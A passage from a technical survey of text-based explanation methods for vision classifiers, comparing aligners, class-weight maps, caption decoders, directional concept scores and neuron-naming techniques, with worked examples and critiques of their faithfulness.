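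The aligner also discards some of the information in z. It maps 2,048 entries to 512, so z can change along at least 1,536 independent directions without affecting h(z) or the score of any phrase. The class weights can still depend on these directions. The practical loss is probably smaller than you would expect from the count, because many entries of z are redundant. But FaithTrace computes its text directions through the same W, so it can't detect a cue that lies entirely in these directions either.

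Classifiers with short feature vectors have the opposite problem. Moayeri and colleagues found that alignment works worse when the source has fewer dimensions than the target, since the regression has too few inputs. They suggest this is one reason some vision transformers are harder to align.

CLIP's space is less unified than the method assumes. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) fit linear maps from two older classifiers, ResNet18 and VGG19, to CLIP and back. They note that CLIP's image and text vectors occupy separate cones, a mismatch known as the modality gap. To reduce it, they subtract the average from the image vectors and from the concept vectors before comparing them. Otherwise, part of every similarity score would reflect only the general difference between images and text.

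The practical effect of these errors is hard to measure because nobody has a list of the true concepts in ResNet-50. In a partial check by Yamauchi and colleagues, the phrase that Text-To-Concept ranked highest for ResNet-50 had a negative directional score in 39% of cases, meaning that a tiny step toward the phrase lowered the predicted class's logit. For random phrases the rate was about 86%, so similarity carries some information about influence, but not enough to rely on. Text-To-Concept's rate was highest, at about 49%, for DINO ViT-S/8, a small vision transformer. Its short feature vector may be the reason, although the networks differ in other ways too. The check itself uses the aligner to define the direction toward a phrase, so it can't distinguish a poor choice of phrase from a poor link.

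*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) uses the same kind of affine map as a basis for formal verification, the attempt to prove properties of a network. Errors in the map matter more here, because a proof about "whiskers" is actually about the direction that the map associates with the word. If that association is wrong, the proof can be valid but not apply to whiskers.

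### Mapping text to the class weights

An alternative is to train the aligner on the classifier's own class names. Moayeri and colleagues tried this in an appendix, training the aligner to place each image's features close to the text vector for the correct class name instead of fitting it to CLIP's image vectors. Averaged over four networks, this version was about 5 percentage points more accurate on tasks that resembled ImageNet, but about 11 points less accurate on unrelated ones, such as recognising textures, colours, shapes and hair colour.

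Both versions used the same features, so the difference comes from the link. A link trained only on class names preserves what separates the classes, but it can lose other information, including the textures, colours and shapes that most concept phrases describe.

Sammani and Deligiannis nevertheless chose class names, for a reason that bears on faithfulness. A classifier's output depends on its class weights w_c as well as on z, and a text encoder aligned only with z ignores those weights. They therefore map text to the weights. Their method turns "tench" into the sentence "an image of a tench", and a text encoder that has never trained on images turns the sentence into a vector. A small two-layer network then converts this vector into a predicted list of weights, ŵ_c. Training minimises

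Σ (1 − cos(ŵ_c, w_c))

over all the classes, where w_c is the true list of weights. The classifier already compares z with w_c to compute its logits. Once the small network can produce weights from text, one can give it any phrase and take the cosine similarity of the result with z. Training takes about ten seconds on one graphics card.

ImageNet provides only 1,000 training examples, one per class, which the network could memorise. To discourage this, Sammani and Deligiannis disturb the network during training with two kinds of dropout. Input dropout sometimes sets half of the text vector's entries to zero. Soft dropout multiplies each output by a learned factor between 0 and 1.

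They trained the map on 900 classes and held out the other 100 for testing. They then generated weights for all 1,000 class names and used these to classify photographs of the held-out classes. For ResNet-50, a squared-error loss gave 3.12% accuracy and the cosine loss gave 5.86%. Input dropout raised this to 17.24%, and soft dropout to 33.28%. An earlier method, ICIS, reached 13.04% with the same text encoder.

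The table shows this result and two others from the same experiments, listing the accuracy of ICIS first and the accuracy of the new map second.

| Classifier | Held-out classes, all 1,000 competing | Held-out classes, only those 100 competing | The 900 training classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 13.04% / 33.28% | 49.80% / 50.88% | 74.18% / 66.77% |
| BEiT-L/16 | 5.72% / 10.84% | 56.96% / 54.10% | 87.79% / 87.57% |
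| ViT-L/16 | 3.76% / 2.22% | 44.98% / 46.62% | 79.98% / 80.14% |

The large gain for ResNet-50 almost disappears when only the held-out classes are candidates, and accuracy on the training classes falls by more than 7 points. This suggests the new map is mainly less biased toward the names it was trained on, and not much better at telling new names apart. The two large transformers, BEiT-L/16 and ViT-L/16, have far lower results when all the classes are candidates, and for ViT-L/16 the new map does slightly worse than the old one.

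The held-out classes were also new only to the map. ResNet-50 had trained on photographs of all 1,000 classes, so its features already separated them. The experiment shows that the map can often place text near an existing set of weights. It doesn't show that the map places "mottled" near the features that respond to mottling, because ResNet-50 has no weights for "mottled" to check against.

Sammani and Deligiannis tested that question more directly by applying the ImageNet map to a data set of 47 texture types. ResNet-50 reached 14.36% accuracy, against about 2% for guessing and 41.7% for CLIP. The best classifier they list reached 20.27%. The classifiers' features, rather than the map, may explain part of the shortfall. But Moayeri and colleagues held the features constant and still found an 11-point loss. Together, the two results suggest that class names are a poor source for the meaning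 of attributes.

Some names are also ambiguous. ImageNet has two classes called "crane", a bird and a machine, and a map that receives only the name can't produce different weights for each. For rarer words, the map relies on classes with similar weights. Sammani and Deligiannis explain that even if the text encoder doesn't recognise "tench", the map can identify it as a fish because the weights for "tench" are close to those for "goldfish".

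An error in the map can be mistaken for a finding about the classifier. ResNet-50's five top phrases for a tench include "metal or plastic" and "wire mesh stretched". These might reflect fishing gear in the training photographs, or the map might have misplaced the phrases. Another classifier's features matched "10 legs", and Sammani and Deligiannis don't check whether that match came from the fish's fins or from an error in the map.

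### Whether better class weights show faithful concepts

Sammani and Deligiannis offer one quantitative argument that their detected concepts are faithful to the features. They trained the map on all 1,000 class names, then replaced ResNet-50's weights with the predicted ones. Accuracy fell from 76.13% to 63.42%, even though the map had been trained on those names. They then added the top 15 detected concepts to the class names, averaged the text vectors, and predicted the weights again, which raised accuracy to 73.66%. They argue that only faithful concepts would improve the weights.

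The appendix repeats the experiment on 13 more classifiers and reports similar gains, such as an increase from 64.09% to 71.10% for DenseNet121. However, it has no control that uses random phrases, or phrases from the correct class's list that the method ranked low. Without such a control, at least three other explanations could account for the gain.

The simplest explanation is that the phrases help the text encoder. They come from lists that GPT-3.5 wrote when prompted for features that distinguish each class, so "a freshwater fish" may give the encoder information about "tench" that the name alone does not. In a separate experiment, adding just the type of object, such as "fish" or "bird", improved accuracy on held-out classes from 33.28% to 35.16%. Another possibility is that averaging 15 text vectors makes the map less sensitive to wording. Sammani and Deligiannis document this sensitivity,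 finding that changing "an image of a …" to "a black and white image of the …" lowers accuracy by about 3 points.

The selection rule could also produce part of the gain. It picks the phrases whose mapped vectors are closest to z, so mixing them in tends to move the generated weights toward z whatever the phrases mean. The gain does show that the phrases carry useful information about the classes. At most, this supports the claim that the features represent the concepts. It doesn't show whether the prediction depended on those concepts.

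### Matching the classifier's outputs

*CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, a follow-up from the same group, reverses the direction of the map but still uses the class names. A small network converts z into a vector in a text encoder's space. The vector's similarities to the 1,000 class names serve as new class scores. Training uses the ImageNet photographs without their labels and pushes the resulting probabilities toward the classifier's own. This link reproduces the classifier's behaviour much better than the earlier one. ResNet-50 scores 75.80%, compared with 76.13% originally, and the average drop across 40 classifiers is about 0.2 points.

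The paper's case for concepts is that a text encoder places class names near related words. "Goldfish" lies near "freshwater", "fins" and "orange", so features that land near "goldfish" should also match those words. This works, but phrase scores depend on class scores in a way that the accuracy figures don't show. With 1,000 class names and text vectors of only a few hundred entries, the vector of any phrase is almost certainly a weighted sum of class-name vectors. The phrase's score is then the same weighted sum of the class scores. If the vector for "orange" equaled 0.6 × "goldfish" + 0.4 × "orange (fruit)", an image's score for "orange" would be 0.6 times its goldfish score plus 0.4 times its fruit score.

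The text encoder alone sets those weights. A high score for "orange" would therefore mean that the classifier's outputs resemble its outputs for things that people describe as orange. The score could be high for a goldfish that isn't orange, if the classifier still recognised it.

The method can still find real biases. For a dumbbell, the top phrase was "lift arm on the side", which fits a known quirk of ImageNet, where most dumbbell photographs include an arm. But a text encoder may well place lifting and arms near "dumbbell" anyway, so this example doesn't show that the phrase came from the classifier.

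### Writing whole sentences

A map from text to the classifier's space can score sentences as well as phrases, and Sammani and Deligiannis use theirs to steer a language model, the smallest version of GPT-2. They keep the model's weights fixed and attach a prefix in front of the text. The prefix is a few adjustable vectors that influence every word the model generates, and they tune it separately for each image.

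Suppose the sentence so far is "this is a". GPT-2 generates 512 likely next words, such as "cat", "jacket" and "water". The text encoder and the map turn each continuation into a vector, which the method compares with z. The method then adjusts the prefix so that GPT-2 assigns more probability to continuations whose vectors are more similar to z, while an extra penalty keeps the language fluent. It adds the most likely word under the new prefix, then repeats the process for the next word. Each run produces one sentence of at most 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). After 20 runs, the method keeps the sentence with the highest CLIP-Score, a measure of how well a text fits an image. One explanation takes about 35 seconds.

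The sentence for the leatherback turtle labelled "volcano" mentions the "bright red glow" and "fire burning on the volcano lava flows", but a photograph of a turtle shows neither fire nor lava. The classifier chose "volcano" because z matched the volcano weights best, and the map sends text about volcanoes close to those weights. Sentences about lava should therefore score well for almost any picture with that label. The red glow may describe what was unusual about this turtle, or it may be another thing people write about volcanoes. Comparing the sentence with those for correctly labelled volcanoes would help to tell which, as would the recolouring test suggested earlier.

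Sammani and Deligiannis made the final choice with CLIP-Score, a separate measure, to avoid favouring sentences that exploit the one used to guide the writing. But CLIP-Score doesn't use the classifier, so the final choice depends on CLIP, which the method was designed to do without.

Errors in the link also appear in the generated sentences. For a pill bottle photographed with jars in the background, the explanation mentioned caffeine and garlic powder, and for a crossword puzzle it mentioned computer tests. For a crane, the method produced obscenities, because one word for a male bird has a second meaning. Sammani and Deligiannis attribute the garlic and the obscenities to words being close together in the embedding space. Readers can recognize garlic as an error, but the same mechanism can just as easily produce a wrong word that seems plausible.

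### Decoders trained on captions

Some methods instead learn to generate text from pairs of images and captions. Dani, Rio-Torto and colleagues (2023) introduced DeViL, in which a translator network turns a classifier's features into a prompt for a language model whose weights stay fixed. They trained the translator on three million captioned images from the web to make the real captions more probable.

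Captions describe whole pictures, but Dani and colleagues also want to describe single locations and layers. During training they average the features over the image and randomly leave out locations and entire layers, so that the translator can handle partial input. When they decoded only the last layer of one network, training with these omissions raised the CIDEr score, which measures agreement with human captions, from 4.7 to 75.9.

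DeViL's output depends on the features it decodes. For one spot in a photograph, it decoded ResNet-50's last convolutional layer as "pizza on a wooden table" and an earlier layer as "a plate of food at the table". In another picture, DeViL's output reflected the written word "pizza" when it decoded CLIP's encoders but not when it decoded a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. A system that captioned the picture regardless of the features wouldn't show these differences.

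This is evidence of what the classifier represents, and the training target adds its own bias. As Sammani and Deligiannis object, DeViL treats captions as explanations, so it learns what people write about pictures. Its translator and language model are also far more flexible than an affine aligner. The language model can add the table under the pizza from patterns it learned in captions, and the finished sentence doesn't show which words came from the features.

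*Learned Visual Features to Textual Explanations* (Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2023) presents TExplain, a method that is meant to reduce this noise by sampling. Its translator, trained on 14 million image-text pairs, feeds a vision transformer's features to a fixed language model. For each image, the method generates 1,000 sentences and keeps the most frequent words. This should remove accidental words, but not those that the language model regularly adds when describing a certain kind of scene.

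Taghanaki and colleagues tested TExplain by adding red apples to every cat picture in a training set of cats and dogs. They trained an encoder on this set, then added apples to both the cat and dog pictures in the test set. "Apple" was among TExplain's frequent words for the cats but not for the dogs. They take this as proof that TExplain describes what the encoder learned rather than what is in the picture.

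The dog result rules out plain captioning, but it is odd. An encoder that had learned to use apples as a sign of a cat should also register them next to a dog, where the shortcut would cause mistakes. The paper also doesn't report whether adding or removing an apple changed any prediction, so it is unclear whether the encoder relied on the apples.

A second experiment used the words to improve a classifier on Waterbirds, a data set in which the background usually, but not always, matches the type of bird. Taghanaki and colleagues picked out the 29% of training pictures whose most frequent word was not "bird", masked the region for that word, and trained the classifier further on the masked pictures. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 78.0% to 88.2%, compared with 82.3% when they chose and masked the same share at random. This is useful evidence that the words can help to repair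 a classifier, although it comes from only three runs with considerable variation. It is weaker evidence about the link between the words and the classifier's features, because an ordinary captioning model with no connection to the classifier might have picked out many of the same pictures, and the experiment didn't include one for comparison.

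## Choosing the descriptions that bear on the decision

When a classifier's features and a bank of phrases are in the same space, the simplest way to choose an explanation is to rank the phrases by their similarity to the image. Text-To-Concept, the method of Moayeri and colleagues, explained a "cat" prediction with "cushions" this way. The ranking ignores the class weights w_c, so "cushions" can rank first when cushions are conspicuous in the image, even if the last layer gives them no weight.

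The fault is obvious in pictures with several objects. Yamauchi and colleagues retrained the last layer of their classifiers on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs that can each have several labels. For each picture, they pooled the phrase lists of all the classes the classifier predicted. Text-To-Concept's top phrases for one "person" prediction were "sedan shape", "dashboard" and "steering wheel". It would have returned the same three for any other label in that picture, because it doesn't use the class to calculate the ranking.

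The same group has published two remedies. TEXTER builds a synthetic image to show what the neurons behind the prediction respond to. It still ranks phrases by similarity, but uses the synthetic image's features in place of the original's. FaithTrace, which followed in May 2026, keeps the original image's features but ranks phrases by their effect on the logit.

### Describing the neurons behind a score

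TEXTER starts by finding the neurons that contribute most to the logit. In the simplest case, a neuron is one entry of the feature vector z. TEXTER measures contributions with integrated gradients, a standard way of dividing an output among its inputs. It moves from a vector of zeros to z in 100 equal steps, records at each step how fast the logit changes with entry j, and computes

contribution_j = z_j × (average rate of change along the path)

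With a linear last layer, the rate is w_cj at every step, so the contribution is w_cj × z_j. In the toy classifier from the first section, with z = [2, 1, 3] and brambling weights [2, 1, 0], the contributions are 4, 1 and 0. The seeds correctly contribute nothing, because their weight for brambling is 0. TEXTER keeps the six neurons with the highest contributions.

These neurons have no names, so TEXTER uses feature visualisation to create an image that activates them strongly. It adjusts the image over 512 rounds to increase the sum of the six activations. Without constraints, this tends to produce patterns that look like noise. TEXTER therefore uses MACO, a method that treats the image as a sum of waves, fixes the strength of each wave and changes only how the waves line up. The result is called a concept image.

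MACO tends to repeat the same pattern across the picture. To reduce the effect of this repetition, TEXTER cuts out six random patches, each 25% to 30% as wide as the image. It passes each patch through the classifier and the aligner, compares the result with every phrase in the bank, and averages the six similarities for each phrase. For the cat, the top phrase was "whisker spots".

One can also build a concept image for a class that the classifier didn't predict. Yamauchi and colleagues did this for an image of a water snake that a classifier had labelled "stick insect", using one bank of phrases for both classes. The explanations for "stick insect" included "slender antennae" and "slender body segments", and those for "water snake" included "slithering through vegetation" and "venomous look". The researchers conclude that the classifier mistook twig-like fragments in the background for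 an insect's limbs.

### How far to trust a concept image

If a concept image captures the evidence behind a prediction, the classifier should give it the same label as the photograph. Yamauchi and colleagues checked this on 1,000 ImageNet images. They also tested a version of TEXTER that rewrites the features with a sparse autoencoder, then picks six of the autoencoder's units instead of six entries of z. The table shows how often the concept image kept the label, and the average cosine similarity between its logits and the photograph's.

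| Classifier | Label kept, no autoencoder | Label kept, with autoencoder | Logit similarity, no autoencoder | Logit similarity, with autoencoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ViT | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.61 |

The bottom two rows are transformers, for which the method nearly always fails without the autoencoder and nearly always succeeds with it. Yamauchi and colleagues attribute this to transformers mixing many attributes in each entry of z, so that no six entries isolate the evidence. The autoencoder has eight times as many units as z has entries and keeps the most active 10%. For a feature vector of 2,048 entries, about 1,640 of the 16,384 units stay active. That isn't very sparse, but each unit apparently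 has a cleaner meaning than an entry of z. The autoencoder lowers the rate for the other three networks, and for DINO ResNet-50 more than half of the concept images lose the label.

A high rate is partly a result of how TEXTER works. It picks neurons because they raise the logit of the predicted class, then synthesises an image that excites them as much as possible, so the classifier should return that class. ResNet-18 was more confident about the concept images than about the photographs. The transformers' results without the autoencoder show that success isn't guaranteed, so the check can at least catch failures. Yamauchi and colleagues suggest treating a poor result as a warning sign. But keeping the label doesn't mean that the evidence is the same. With the autoencoder, 99% of ViT's concept images kept the label, yet the logit similarity was only 0.44, so the scores across all the classes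 differed considerably from those for the photographs.

The photograph also affects the concept image only by determining which six neurons TEXTER picks. Maximising a neuron shows what excites it most, which may not be what excited it in this photograph. If a neuron responded moderately to the edge of a cushion but would respond strongly to whisker spots, the concept image would show whisker spots.

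This weakens the stick insect example, for much the same reason that sentences about lava were weak evidence about the turtle labelled "volcano". An image that activates the neurons for "stick insect" should match phrases such as "slender antennae" whatever the photograph shows. Removing the twigs from the photograph would be a better test.

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) also raises broader doubts about synthesised images. It compares how Inception-V1, an older ImageNet classifier, processes photographs and synthesised images of the same class. In the first two thirds of the network, the activations for a synthesised cat were no more similar to those for cat photographs than to those for photographs of flowers or pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third. This result may apply only partly to TEXTER, because TEXTER uses features from the end of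 the network, where the match is better, and MACO is newer than the technique tested in the paper.

Geirhos and colleagues also added a few units behind each output of the same network, so that feature visualisation produced unrelated pictures such as the Mona Lisa. Accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The experiment shows that the image that activates a neuron most strongly can be unrelated to how it responds to photographs, although few people would sabotage a classifier this way. The researchers recommend using feature visualisations to form hypotheses and not to confirm them, which seems right for "whisker spots" too.

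### Measuring the effect of a phrase on the logit

FaithTrace tests whether nudging z to match a phrase slightly better raises the logit of the predicted class, and it doesn't need a synthetic image to do so. The test requires a direction in the classifier's feature space for each phrase, which Yamauchi and colleagues derive from the similarity formula.

Let h = Wz + b be the aligned features and ĥ = h / ‖h‖ the same vector scaled to length 1. Let t be the phrase's text vector, also scaled to length 1. Their cosine similarity is

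s = t · ĥ

Differentiating s with respect to h, using the quotient rule, gives

∂s/∂h = (t − sĥ) / ‖h‖

The term sĥ is the part of t that already points along ĥ. Subtracting it leaves only the part at right angles, because cosine similarity ignores length and moving straight outward along ĥ can't improve the match. To get back to the classifier's space, one applies the chain rule, which multiplies by the transpose of W:

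v_t = Wᵀ (t − sĥ) / ‖h‖

This is the direction in which a small change to z raises the similarity fastest. FaithTrace scales it to length 1, written v̂_t, and computes the directional score:

score = (gradient of logit_c with respect to z) · v̂_t

For very small steps, a score of 0.5 means that the logit rises by half the length of the step. FaithTrace ranks all 130 phrases by this score and outputs the top few with positive scores. As expected, it does much better than the earlier methods on a benchmark that uses the same score, because it selects phrases by that score.

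*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) had already used directional derivatives for concepts, with directions taken from example pictures. For the concept "striped", one collects photographs of striped objects and random photographs, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations in some layer of the network. The direction perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary represents stripes.

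In *TextCAVs*, Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024) replaced the example pictures with text. They trained one linear map from CLIP's space to the classifier's and another back, penalising differences between a vector and its copy after both maps. The first map turns a phrase's CLIP embedding into a direction in the classifier's space, and the score is the gradient of the logit along that direction.

Nicolson and colleagues point out that, with a linear last layer, the gradient is w_c for every image, so they could compute it by feeding the network an array of zeros. TextCAVs therefore gives one ranking per class. FaithTrace uses the same constant gradient, and its ranking can differ between two images with the same label only because v_t depends on ĥ and the VLM writes 30 new phrases for each image.

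### A worked example

The following invented case shows how the two ranking rules can disagree. Suppose the aligner changes nothing, so h = z, and let

- z = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1
- class weights w = (2, 1), so the logit is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2
- phrase A = (0, 1) and phrase B = (1, 0)

| | Phrase A | Phrase B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity s | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| t − sz | (−0.48, 0.36) | (0.64, −0.48) |
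| The same, scaled to length 1 | (−0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Directional score | −1.6 + 0.6 = −1 | 1.6 − 0.6 = +1 |

Similarity puts A ahead of B, but the directional score puts B first and rejects A. (The scores are exact opposites because there are only two ways to turn in a plane. With thousands of dimensions, the scores spread out.)

A gets a negative score, even though its own entry has a positive weight, because FaithTrace's direction comes from cosine similarity. Matching A better means turning z toward A, and at a fixed length this reduces the entry for B, which has twice the weight. Adding a little of A to z and changing nothing else would raise the logit.

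For this simple aligner and a z of length 1, the score works out as

score = (w · t − s (w · z)) / √(1 − s²)

A phrase therefore scores negative exactly when w · t is less than s times w · z. For A, w · t is 1 and s times w · z is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so the score is negative. For B, the two values are 2 and 1.2, so the score is positive. With the same text vectors, TextCAVs would rank by w · t alone, giving A a score of 1 and B a score of 2.

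It isn't obvious which version is better. Adding orange plumage to a photograph might increase the classifier's features in one direction without reducing them in any other. In that case, w · t would be the better measure, and FaithTrace would reject some phrases that support the prediction.

### What the score can miss

A more serious problem is that the directional score measures how much an attribute would raise the logit, whether or not the attribute is in the picture. Add a third entry to the example, with z = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and w = (2, 1, 2), and a phrase C = (0, 0, 1). The logit is still 2, with 1.2 from the first entry, 0.8 from the second and nothing from the third. C has a similarity of 0, so the image shows no trace of it. But its directional score is 2, which ties for the highest of the three phrases, so FaithTrace could explain the prediction by an attribute that the image lacks.

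GPT-3.5-turbo writes most of the bank without the photograph, so candidates like C will often appear. In the examples Yamauchi and colleagues show, the winning phrases mostly name something visible, such as "iridescent green plumage" for a bee eater and "yellow contrast" for a ring-necked snake. The problem may therefore be uncommon, but the formula doesn't prevent it. Requiring a minimum similarity before ranking by influence would remove C and keep B.

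The score can also fail for pictures that fit the class very well. If z in the two-entry example pointed in exactly the same direction as w, no small turn could bring it closer to the class, so every phrase would score 0, even those describing the attributes that made the picture such a good example.

FaithTrace selects phrases by the logit of one class, but the label depends on the gap between classes. Suppose a rival class has weights (3, −1) in the two-entry example. Its logit is 1.8 − 0.8 = 1, so the classifier still predicts the original class. But a step toward B raises the rival's logit at a rate of 3 and the original's at a rate of 1. After a step of 0.5, both logits equal 2.5, and any further step toward B changes the label. B therefore has a positive score for the predicted class even though moving toward B favours the rival. The difference between the two classes' weights could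 replace w_c to explain why the classifier assigned one label rather than the other. Yamauchi and colleagues use the margin over the strongest rival in part of their evaluation, but not to select phrases.

It is also uncertain whether v̂_t matches the meaning of the phrase. To check this, Yamauchi and colleagues added 100 times v̂_t to the features of a photograph and used MACO to synthesise an image with the resulting features. The images for "sandy-colored plumage" and "vibrant blue plumage" showed feather-like structures in those colours, and the image for "perched on rock" showed rocky textures. These results are encouraging, because a badly wrong direction would probably not produce recognisable rocks. But they are a few chosen examples, and synthesised images have the weaknesses described above.

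The large step also causes a problem, because v̂_t is the best direction only for a small step. In the two-entry example, moving z by 0.75 along A's direction aligns it exactly with A, but moving it by 100 overshoots and reduces the similarity from its initial 0.8 to about 0.6. How much this matters for a real classifier depends on the length of z relative to the step.

### Aquariums and wetlands

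The most useful explanations reveal a shortcut. The two best examples from this work are the "glass aquarium" behind a goldfish and the "wetland habitat" behind a jay that a classifier labelled "little blue heron".

TEXTER's results suggest that the aquarium's role in classifying goldfish may depend on the classifier. TEXTER returned colour phrases such as "bright orange coloration" for ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, but "glass aquarium" for the transformer DINO ViT-S/8. Yamauchi and colleagues see this as part of a pattern in which transformers use context more. The spoonbill is another example, with TEXTER returning phrases such as "group feeding behavior" for the two transformers.

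For the jay, "wetland habitat" had a directional score of 0.059. The top phrases from Text-To-Concept and TEXTER, "bird in motion" and "foraging behavior", each scored about −0.01. The heron training images contain wetlands, so it is plausible that the classifier learned the background along with the bird. But the score shows only that turning the features toward "wetland habitat" would raise the heron logit. It doesn't establish that the classifier detected a wetland in this photograph, or that a wetland raises the heron logit more than the jay logit.

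The direction may also represent more than wetlands. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) warns that concept directions can be entangled, so that moving toward one concept also moves toward others. People often write about herons and wetlands together, so a step toward "wetland habitat" could easily be a step toward "heron" as well. Nicolson and colleagues used a bank for ImageNet that allowed class names. The top concepts for the class "bullfrog" included "american bullfrog", "green frog" and "boreal toad", while those for "orangutan" included "orangutan" and "howler monkey". The text that raises a class's logit most therefore often names the class or something like it. If a bank excludes class names, the top concept may be whichever remaining phrase is closest in meaning.

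To test this, one could rank the 130 phrases by their similarity to the words "little blue heron", without using the classifier. If "wetland habitat" still came first, its directional score would add little evidence about what this classifier had learned.

Nicolson and colleagues provided better evidence that directional scores can detect a learned shortcut by planting one. They trained two ResNet-50 classifiers on chest X-rays. For one, they removed every patient who had atelectasis (a collapsed lung) but no support device such as a tube or pacemaker, so that in training a collapsed lung always came with a device. They then ranked 5,000 sentences from radiologists' reports by directional score. Of the top 50 sentences for atelectasis, 44 mentioned support devices for the biased classifier, compared with 13 for the normal one. The share of sentences relevant to the disease was 4% for the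 biased classifier and 56% for the normal one.

The two classifiers had the same design and Nicolson and colleagues ranked the same sentences for both, so the difference almost certainly reflects what the biased classifier learned. The biased classifier's scores for detecting atelectasis also support this, rising from 0.68 on the ordinary test images to 0.81 on test images with the same bias (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). TextCAVs also helped to identify all four faults that the organisers of an interpretability competition had hidden in ImageNet classifiers.

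However, the normal classifier's 13 sentences about devices would be hard to interpret on their own. Nicolson and colleagues give three possible reasons for such unexpected sentences: the classifier really uses the feature, the map between the two spaces is imperfect, or gradients are inherently noisy. Noisy gradients seem unlikely here because with a linear last layer the gradient is a fixed list of weights. The other two reasons are hard to tell apart without a second classifier for comparison, which the goldfish and heron examples lack.

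Photographs can provide a more direct test. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) call a spurious feature harmful if it triggers a label when the object is absent. They split each class's logit into components, using the products of weights and features, and a person looked at the training images that activated each component most. This took about 45 seconds per class and found 322 spurious features in 233 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. One component for "hummingbird" corresponded to bird feeders, which are visible in about 15% of that class's training images. The researchers then searched the web for pictures of feeders without hummingbirds, and four ImageNet classifiers labelled such pictures "hummingbird", including some that showed bees.

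This approach needs no concept bank, so it can find shortcuts that no LLM would list, though a person has to recognise and name them. Its standard is also demanding, since a classifier might give some weight to aquariums without labelling an empty one "goldfish". Neuhaus and colleagues accept that using context isn't always harmful, since people do it too.

Changing the background and measuring the loss of accuracy is a weaker test. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) describes a case where CLIP recognised a water ouzel by the surrounding water, but argues that a fall in accuracy doesn't by itself prove that a model relies on the background. A goldfish in a muddy pond may be harder to recognise simply because it is harder to see.

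The most informative pictures for the aquarium would be tanks without goldfish, particularly tanks containing other fish. For the wetland, they would be wetlands without herons, and copies of the misclassified photograph with only the background changed. If the classifier still labelled the jay a "little blue heron" against a garden hedge, "wetland habitat" would be the wrong explanation, however high its directional score.

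## Naming neurons and directions inside the network

TEXTER has to synthesise an image from the six neurons behind a prediction because the neurons have no names. If every neuron had a reliable name, one could list the names of the neurons that contributed most and skip the image. Several methods try to provide such names by labelling parts of the network based on their responses to many images. Each part is labelled once, and anyone can reuse the label for any prediction. A part can be a single neuron, a direction that combines many neurons, or a unit of a sparse autoencoder.

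### Early neuron names

Researchers usually compare newer methods with MILAN (2022) and CLIP-Dissect (2023). MILAN collects the images that activate a neuron most and uses a captioning model trained on human annotations to describe what they share. MILAN can write any phrase, while CLIP-Dissect is limited to a fixed list of words, often the 20,000 most common in English. CLIP scores how well each word fits each image in a collection, and CLIP-Dissect picks the word whose scores best match the neuron's responses to those images.

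A fixed list may lack the right word, as with any concept bank, while free text can be too vague to use. In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) found that MILAN's descriptions included "white areas", "similar patterns" and even "nothing". They also warn that a neuron's strongest responses may not be typical of it, which is also a weakness of TEXTER's concept images.

### Drawing a name to see whether the neuron responds

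Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, turn naming into a loop of guessing and testing. Their method, LINE, needs a neuron's activations but not the network's weights. It starts with the 1,000 ImageNet class names and measures the neuron's average response to 50 photographs of each class. It keeps the five names with the highest averages and adds five random ones for variety. It then repeats these steps:

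1. An LLM (Llama 3.1 8B) receives the names with their scores and proposes a new name of one to three words.
2. An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, draws five realistic pictures for the name, with varying angles and lighting.
3. The network processes the pictures, and the neuron's average response becomes the name's score.
4. The name joins the list with its score, and the LLM uses the longer list in the next round.

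After ten rounds, the LLM proposes a name that summarizes the top three, and LINE scores it the same way. LINE then chooses the name with the highest score.

The table shows part of one run for a neuron in a ResNet-50 trained to recognise scenes from the Places365 data set.

| Round | Name | Neuron's average response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | pool table | 0.88 |
| Start | dumbbell | 0.72 |
| Start | barbell | 0.62 |
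| Start | chocolate sauce | 0.06 |
| 2 | flat surface | 0.11 |
| 3 | weightlifting | 1.46 |
| 6 | iron | 0.23 |
| 10 | weight bar | 0.64 |
| Summary | table-based exercise | 0.66 |

"Flat surface" was a reasonable guess from "pool table", but its low score ruled it out. The next guess, "weightlifting", scored far higher than any of the starting names. The loop helped, because a method limited to ImageNet's class names would have returned "pool table".

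But "weightlifting" doesn't explain why pool tables activated the neuron more than dumbbells did. The neuron may respond to two unrelated things, or to something that gyms and games rooms have in common. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that the LLM focused too much on weightlifting and neglected other features that might matter. It also wasted three of the ten rounds on names already on the list.

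The starting names can also steer the search away from the right description, even though the LLM can propose any phrase. One neuron in another network seemed to respond to graduation attire, but LINE didn't find this. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the starting names from ImageNet, which had nothing to do with graduations.

### Scoring names with generated images

To compare naming methods, Kopf and colleagues developed CoSy, a test that also draws the name. An image generator produces pictures of the name, and the network processes them along with a control set of ordinary photographs. If the name is right, the neuron should respond more to the generated pictures. CoSy measures this in two ways:

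- AUC is the share of all pairs of one control photograph and one generated picture in which the generated picture activates the neuron more. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.
- Mean activation difference (MAD) is the average response to the generated pictures minus the average response to the controls, divided by the standard deviation of the control responses.

Suppose a neuron's responses are 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four control photographs, and 3.5 and 5 for two generated pictures. The generated picture gets the higher response in seven of the eight pairs, so the AUC is 0.875. The average response is 2.5 for the controls and 4.25 for the generated pictures, and the standard deviation of the control responses is 1.29, so the MAD is about 1.4.

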